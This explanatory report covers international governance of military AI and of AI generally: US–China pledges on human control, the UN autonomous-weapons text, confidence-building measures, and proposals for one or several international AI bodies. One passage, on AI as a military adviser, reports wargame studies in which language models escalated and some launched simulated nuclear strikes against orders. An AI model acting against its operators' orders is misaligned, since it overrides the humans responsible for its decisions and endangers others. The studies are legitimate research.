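The main agreements and texts differ a good deal in what they ask of states.

| Agreement or text | What it rules out or requires | Who accepted it | How others might learn of a breach |
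|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi | Spies, a defector or the launch itself |
| US–China understanding, November 2026 | No major military operation without human involvement | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Neither government has said |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Mostly what states choose to publish |
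| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Human judgement and control, and compliance with the laws of war | Experts from the member states, by consensus; not binding | Investigations after an attack |

The 2024 statement has the clearest backing. The White House said Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

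The statement concerns only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse the radar data that convinced a president an attack was under way. This matters because the American plan that Fujimoto and Benz describe would also connect the nuclear command system to the wider network. A president might have only minutes to judge a warning and little chance to question how a machine had produced it.

Nobody could easily verify the 2024 promise, but neither side has much reason to break it, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that situation, although it reportedly kept a few officers involved.

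The 2026 understanding is broader, but there is less evidence of what the two sides agreed. That evidence comes mainly from a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

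Many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The first version of the rule might forbid this, while the second would almost certainly allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

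The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither version. It includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but does not mention military operations. The United States had not published its own account a day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

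Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, since official summaries leave out a lot. But if an American official later accused China of breaking the understanding, China could reply that it had never published such a promise. Even a two-sentence joint text would remove that excuse.

The understanding has not slowed American plans for autonomous weapons either. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. A commander could launch thousands of drones that choose their own targets, and the operation would still have begun with a human decision.

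### Declarations on responsible use

Larger groups of states have signed political declarations, which are public promises without legal force. The United States launched one in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A draft also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

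A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced its own texts. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul text went further than the Biden–Xi statement by calling for human control over actions critical to informing nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

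The declarations mostly describe what a careful military would do anyway, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill the soldiers who use it. Other states cannot check whether a signatory's tests are adequate. However, a state with little experience of AI can use the declarations as a starting point for its own rules, and allies that follow similar procedures may find it easier to fight together.

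### Defining an autonomous weapon

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. The negotiators needed a definition that did not depend on a weapon's appearance or its use of AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, a person may control every shot from a military drone, while some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

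GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that under a later version, whether a system qualifies depends on its capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that normally waits for an operator's approval could therefore qualify if it also has a mode that doesn't require approval.

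The chair also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that the system finds. Officers who spot a particular column of tanks and send missiles to attack it have chosen the targets themselves. But the definition covers drones sent into a valley to attack any tank there, because the drones select their targets from a category.

This definition is workable for a narrow weapon, because engineers who captured a drone could examine its software and sensors to find out whether it could select targets by itself. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the experts' text affirms that the laws of war apply and calls for human judgement and control. It does not ban every weapon that fits the definition. Engineers might learn from a captured drone that it could select targets by itself, but not whether an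 army had let it do so in a particular attack.

States also disagree about what control means. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal standard, did not require constant human control and did not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

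The text says less about who may make or sell such weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and other issues. Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to others. These omissions matter because the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons. A rule on how armies use weapons would do little to prevent that, but export controls on complete weapons might help. Some delegations also objected to the word "shall" in the text because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

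### The outcome of the 2026 conference

The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September, but the convention's review conference in November did not agree to turn it into a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called it a missed opportunity.

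Support for a treaty has grown quickly. At the start of a week of talks in March, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 40 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end of the week, it counted more than 70. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed plans for binding rules that about 100 countries supported.

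Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and go further than the current text. The ICRC, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Such a ban would be somewhat easier to check than a requirement for human judgement, because engineers could look for software that recognises people, although the same software also helps a weapon avoid them. The states most likely to use these weapons would probably stay out of the treaty.

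### When AI advises or plans

A general-purpose model used as an adviser falls largely outside the UN definition. For example, a model might read intelligence reports and recommend ten targets, and an officer might then order attacks on all ten. The model has identified and selected the targets, but the officer has intervened before anyone fires. The same is true if a model drafts an invasion plan that a general signs.

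Military advice from AI could be more dangerous than a faulty drone because it could influence a whole campaign. Fujimoto and Benz review an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models made military and diplomatic decisions for imaginary countries. Their options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem.

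These results are weak evidence of how today's models would behave in a real headquarters, because the models tested are now old and were playing a game in which a nuclear strike carried no penalty. The results still show why having a person make the final decision is not enough. If a model offers an officer only attacks, the officer may approve one without asking why the model did not suggest waiting.

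No government is likely to accept a ban on military advice from AI, and nobody could enforce one, since an officer can ask a model for advice on an ordinary laptop. States could more plausibly agree that certain decisions must involve several people, or that officers must also consider an analysis prepared without AI. In either case, they would have to trust one another to comply.

### Can outsiders see human control?

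Outsiders can sometimes tell when humans must have had little control over attacks. Suppose ten officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets. They have an average of two hours for each target if there are 40 attacks a day, but only one minute if there are 4,800. A rival that could count the attacks and estimate the number of officers could calculate the maximum average review time.

This upper limit doesn't show how carefully the officers used the time, and the rival might not know how many officers there were. Even people close to an operation can disagree about how carefully officers check targets. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on some targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to check targets independently.

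Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. An army could log who approved each attack and when, and give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the log each day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would let investigators confirm later that the log had not been altered. The army would still have to be willing to show them the log, and they would learn from it only that someone had pressed a button.

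Behaviour is not always easier to check than capability. Other states can see a drone enter their airspace or a ship fire, but not how the decision was made. An agreement about human control therefore needs supporting rules about things other states can see.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures aim to reduce the risk of war through transparency and cooperation, without limiting weapons. The incident channel between the United States and China is one example. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They recommend confidence-building measures instead.

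Notifications are among the simplest confidence-building measures. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range missiles. States could likewise announce the area and dates of large exercises with autonomous ships or aircraft in advance. A neighbour that then saw 200 uncrewed boats leave port would be less likely to mistake them for an invasion, and satellites could confirm whether the boats stayed in the announced area. But a state can also use notice of an exercise to hide preparations for an attack. Russia described its build-up around Ukraine before the 2022 invasion as exercises.

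Exchanges on testing need more care. Two navies might compare how they make sure a drone stops attacking when it loses contact with its operator, without revealing their code. But if one learned that the other's drones always flew home when they lost their radio link, it could jam the link to send them away. The navies could safely discuss which failures to test for while keeping secret exactly how their own drones respond.

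Rules for encounters between militaries are the best test of whether states can govern behaviour. Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships had to avoid collisions and could not simulate attacks on each other. Officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it required no inspections because each crew could see what the other ship did.

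The United States and China have had voluntary rules for encounters between their forces since 2014. They could agree on how these rules apply to uncrewed craft, for example by requiring the craft to identify themselves and keep away from crewed ships. If an American drone boat repeatedly cut across the path of Chinese ships, China would have radar records of it and the United States would be responsible for stopping it, whether the cause was an order, a software fault or a hacker.

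Rules that require rival navies to keep their drones at a distance from each other would help most in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid an accidental war. Neither navy would follow them once a war had started.

### Are promises worth having if nobody can check them?

Critics of unverifiable pledges argue that only honest states will keep them. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The temptation to skip that approval is strongest for small drones, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need the link. States also leave even legally binding treaties when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty against anti-personnel mines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

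Defenders answer that a pledge can change what armed forces do long before anyone tests it in war. Officials write it into doctrine, instructors teach it and engineers design an approval step into the weapon. An officer who refuses to remove that step can cite a rule. National law can make the rule harder to drop. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

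A pledge of human control may also help after an accident. If an autonomous aircraft attacked a foreign ship, a government that had made the pledge would find it easier to admit a malfunction than to defend the attack as lawful. It could apologise, ground the aircraft and explain what had gone wrong. The victim would have some reason to believe the explanation if the government had followed the encounter rules before the attack.

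Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. Most governments would gain little by breaking the nuclear promise and would run a terrible risk, so the promise is useful even without inspections. A promise to keep people in control of every drone is much weaker, because breaking it could win battles and would be hard to prove. Governments can probably keep Bessent's version, which covers only major operations, because leaders want to decide for themselves whether to start a war. But it leaves most choices about whom to kill to each army's rules.

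## One international body or several

Presidents negotiated the pledges on military AI, transport officials wrote the rules for driverless cars, and the companies that make DNA answer mostly to national governments. These arrangements are the beginnings of a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority above them. The alternative is one international body for all of AI.

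In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many different problems for one body. The arguments for one body are still worth considering, and some have become stronger as people use general-purpose models for more kinds of work.

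### The case for one institution

A single general-purpose model may write a bank's software, advise a doctor and operate a biological design tool. A banking regulator, a health agency and an arms control body could each check the use it knows about and still leave nobody responsible for the model itself. A rule about chips or training data would also affect almost every use of AI, whichever body adopted it.

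Separate bodies can also work against each other. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with HFCs. But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty promoted chemicals that contribute to climate change. States did not agree to phase them down until 2016. The same could happen with AI if a development agency encouraged companies to publish model weights so that poorer countries could use them, while a security body tried to keep the same models from criminals.

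If several bodies cover the same subject, powerful states can also take an issue to the one that suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, see the same opportunity in AI standards, because at least four international bodies write them and companies can choose among them. But forum shopping is not always harmful. The treaty against anti-personnel mines exists because its supporters left a forum that was making no progress.

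Small states complain that each additional body means more travel, reports and meetings. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow ten negotiations, but it could concentrate its staff on a single body. On the other hand, the Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge argues that the Southeast Asian group ASEAN has more influence over AI rules than one would expect from its technology, because it hosts talks that the United States, China and India all want to join. A regional group can host such talks more easily than one small country can.

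A central institution may also have more authority. Cihon and colleagues point out that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. An AI body with similar authority could influence treaties on other subjects. But the WTO had strong American support when it was new, and Cihon and colleagues accept that its power may simply have come from the United States.

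China is now among the main supporters of a central role for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that no country can escape cross-border risks and that national rules cannot contain them. It also blames export controls for leaving less room to cooperate. A UN system would suit China, which is the main target of those controls and can expect support from many developing countries. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could add another competing body.

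### The case for several

The tasks described so far involve different groups of countries and move at different speeds. A warning about escaped AI agents has to reach one foreign government within hours. Rules for driverless cars took ten years, and dozens of countries had to accept them. Officials can discuss car safety in public, but few governments would discuss weaknesses in their own networks before 193 delegations.

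One organisation could have a separate department for each task, but its members would still vote on a common budget and leadership. A dispute in one department could then stop work in the others, much as export controls took over the American and Chinese talks on AI risk in 2024. With several bodies, states can make progress where they agree. They can also begin with informal promises, which the Carnegie Endowment considers important because states will not agree on treaties for many AI issues soon.

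Large negotiations tend to be slow. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks: in 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%, and in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later talks also covered new subjects, such as services, so the number of countries does not explain the whole delay. But an AI body with universal membership and a broad mandate would face both causes of delay.

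Seeking wide membership can also weaken a treaty's rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left anyway. If an AI treaty were written so that both the United States and China would sign it, its obligations might be just as light.

The most serious worry about a single body is that its failure could leave every job undone. Suppose that any international body has a 20% chance of failing. If one body does five jobs, there is a 20% chance that none of them gets done. If five bodies do one job each and fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.03%, but the chance that at least one fails is 67%.

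Whether several bodies are safer than one depends on how closely their jobs are connected. A failed treaty on autonomous weapons would not make cars more dangerous. But a limit on training needs a threshold, inspectors and penalties, and it fails if any of these is missing. If each body had an independent 20% chance of failing, the limit would have a 49% chance of failing with three bodies handling one part each, compared with 20% for a single body. It makes sense to give all the parts of one agreement to the same body and to use separate bodies for agreements that can work alone.

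Roberts and colleagues would strengthen existing bodies before creating new ones. They want these bodies to share information, agree on targets, form partnerships and settle conflicts over who does what. They also suggest that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could supply expert analysis, ideally at the request of the more representative G20. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when action by states, cities and companies replaced the search for one central agreement.

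This coordination would be cheap, but it cannot create political will. Roberts and colleagues themselves report that all G20 members endorse "fairness" in AI, although the EU and China disagree widely about what this permits in facial recognition. Climate policy is also a mixed precedent, because emissions continued to rise after Copenhagen. Gradual progress may be enough for a problem that grows over decades, but it is less likely to be enough for a capability that spreads within months.

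### Four institutions for advanced AI

Proposals for "an AI agency" often combine functions that should be separate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight functions, from safety research to the control of chips and other inputs, and groups them into four possible institutions.

| Institution | Functions | Existing models | Main difficulties |
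|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and help states apply them; perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs | ICAO, IAEA | AI changes faster than standards; states need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced models and give more countries access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Dangerous models could spread; access alone may not help poor countries much |
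| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety research | CERN | Companies may refuse access; developers could lose safety staff |

All four bodies would deal with highly capable general-purpose models, so they would not cover radiology software or most biological design tools. Even within that field, their jobs conflict, because the Collaborative would spread access to powerful models while the Governance Organization might restrict what people need to build them.

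Ho and colleagues nevertheless see a reason to link the two, since access to the Collaborative's models could be the reward for accepting the Governance Organization's rules. The Collaborative could also use its models to fix weaknesses in important infrastructure or give experts an early look at threats that other models will soon pose. But a model capable enough for this work would be dangerous if it leaked.

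The AI Safety Project would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting what each researcher can see. Testing how a model behaves may require only online access. Research into how it works internally requires the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model.

The Commission fits well with the Safety Project, since researchers could investigate questions that the Commission's assessments left open. It fits less well with the Governance Organization, because if a scientific finding automatically led to restrictions, governments and companies would have a strong reason to interfere with the finding.

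### What major powers have accepted before

A design that seems sensible in theory may still depend on concessions that the strongest states have never made. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) classify forms of governance by who enforces them and by whether they apply to a technology's development, spread or use. They then look for precedents among technologies of great military importance.

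They find only one multilateral form with a strong precedent, which they call "NPT+". Under it, a few states keep the technology and agree on norms for its use. These states stop it from spreading to others and, in return, share its peaceful benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main example.

Such a regime is comparatively easy to set up because it protects the position of the states that must enforce it. They can track goods across borders without opening their own laboratories to inspectors. Cheating also matters less, since a tenth nuclear-armed state changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

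Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The superpowers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. They gave up little by joining the Outer Space Treaty, because few people thought nuclear weapons would be useful in orbit. The United States also accepted limits on missile defences in a 1972 treaty, but left the treaty once such defences began to look practical.

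The interwar naval treaties are a possible exception, since battleships were then among the most powerful weapons. But the precedent is not very encouraging, because Japan withdrew and the limits collapsed in the 1930s.

Non-proliferation also has weaknesses. It works best if the danger levels off, as it partly did once the nuclear powers had enough weapons to deter an attack and gained little from more. If each new AI model offers another large advantage, the few states that have the technology will keep racing. Non-proliferation also requires them to keep the technology to themselves, which is difficult when open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months.

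Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the idea of an international monopoly, like the one proposed in the Baruch Plan. It would require less intrusive monitoring than verified limits because nobody outside the monopoly could legitimately do the same work. But states would have to give up more sovereignty, which they refused to do for nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of these forms is most feasible.

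### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The IAEA is a poor model for inspecting American and Chinese data centres, which is what people who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals and open only selected civilian sites. An AI agency with the same rules would mainly inspect countries other than the United States and China, the two that matter most.

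*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them criticise the comparison with the IAEA, citing the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of tracking software, the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. They also note that no event has united governments about AI the way the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons.

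These objections apply more to some kinds of AI than to others. Roberts and colleagues argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. This is true of biological design tools but much less true of frontier training, which depends on specialised chips. Even so, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a model's weights. The nuclear comparison may therefore help in designing an agency for large training runs, but it is of little use for one that covers AI in general.

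Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful in three ways even if the two technologies are not very similar. It provides concepts such as deterrence, offers cautionary examples of approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan, for instance, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in American dominance, and China might see an American proposal for an AI monopoly in the same way. Hatz selected only works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, so the review does not show how many experts find the comparison useful. But it gives good reasons to study the nuclear record without copying the agency.

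### Work that spans every kind of AI

Inspectors of data centres and auditors of medical devices have little to teach each other, but a few jobs are useful for every kind of AI. One is agreeing on common terms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but its source relies on news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects more media attention. A shared definition of an incident would make such counts more useful to hospitals, navies and AI companies. Another job is providing experts to governments that cannot afford their own.

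Scientific assessment is the best candidate for a single international body. States can share an account of the evidence without agreeing on policy, and experts on one kind of AI need to know about the others. For example, a specialist in biological tools would underestimate their danger without knowing how well general-purpose agents can operate them.

There are now two international assessments of AI. At a British summit in 2023, 28 countries agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly set up the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy.

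| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards, without recommending policies | Assess research on opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policies | Let governments and others exchange views and experience |
| Membership | More than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
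| Scope | General-purpose AI only | All AI outside the military field | All AI outside the military field |
| Output planned for or published in 2026 | Second full report, in February | First annual summary report | First meeting, scheduled for Geneva in July |

The Safety Report had a head start of more than two years on the UN panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members only in February 2026, over American objections, which left them about five months before the Dialogue's planned meeting. That is very little time for such a broad field. The IPCC report that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers.

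The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world than the Safety Report does, because its rules call for a balance of regions and allow no more than two members of the same nationality. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat for the Safety Report, which may make some governments suspicious of the report. But Ho and colleagues warn that broad representation can make it harder to reach scientific conclusions on a subject as uncertain as AI.

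The UN panel could use the Safety Report's findings on general-purpose models and spend its own time on narrow systems, the effects on poorer countries and how different kinds of AI interact. Some overlap would still be worthwhile, because political pressure on one group would not silence the other. Neither has a mandate to examine military AI in depth, and neither can freely publish classified results on cyber capabilities. Governments would need a smaller, more secretive group for this work.

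### A framework convention with protocols

States could also share some institutions without putting every rule in one treaty. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines whether a framework convention could do this for AI. States would first agree on a parent treaty with general goals, broad duties, a secretariat and regular conferences. They would add detailed rules later in separate agreements called protocols, and each state could choose which to join.

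Villalobos and Maas warn that the parent treaty could remain vague and the protocols might never follow. They therefore favour a hybrid that includes firm rules where states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules for shipping waste and postponing the harder question of who pays for damage until a later protocol.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also called a framework convention, but it could not easily play this role. Other states can join only with the unanimous consent of its members, and its exceptions exclude many of the most serious risks.

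Two environmental treaties with the same design have had very different results. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but states added them only two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and national parliaments don't have to ratify the change. Members have since phased out almost all of these chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

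The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The United States joined the convention but never ratified Kyoto, whose commitments were more costly than Montreal's. So the framework can help states negotiate, but it cannot make them want to accept costly commitments.

An AI convention would probably have the same uneven results. Its parent treaty could cover common definitions, scientific assessment and help for poorer countries. The protocols might look like this:

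| Protocol | What members might promise | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Declare large training runs and, later, accept a limit and inspections | Once the United States and China join |
| AI incidents | Warn any state that an accident might harm or mislead | Once any two members join |
| Biology | Screen DNA orders and restrict the most dangerous data and tools | Once the countries with most DNA suppliers join |
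| Cyber | Report software flaws by a deadline and help states under attack | With only a few members, since each repair helps everyone |
| Military uses | Keep people in control of nuclear decisions and follow rules for encounters between drones | Once rival armed forces join |

Cars and medical devices hardly need a protocol, because WP.29 and the IMDRF already deal with them. The convention could simply give these bodies a way to exchange evidence about the general-purpose models that manufacturers now build into their products.

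The conditions in the right-hand column matter because a protocol that takes effect with the wrong members can do more harm than good. Twenty states with no frontier developers could ratify limits on training without slowing anyone down, and governments might then think they had solved the problem. The Montreal Protocol avoided this because it could take effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

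States can usually join a protocol only if they have joined the parent treaty, but Villalobos and Maas note that some framework conventions have related agreements that non-members can join. An AI convention should probably allow this too. A country that objected to the rest of the convention could then still agree to screen DNA, which would make everyone else safer.

If an AI convention took as long as the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, its first limits would arrive after many generations of frontier models. The United States might also leave the convention, as President Trump ordered it to leave the climate convention in January 2026. Governments can avoid some of the delay by making the easier agreements separately and bringing them into a convention later. Trade rules developed this way, though it took almost half a century for the many separate agreements to come together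 in the WTO.
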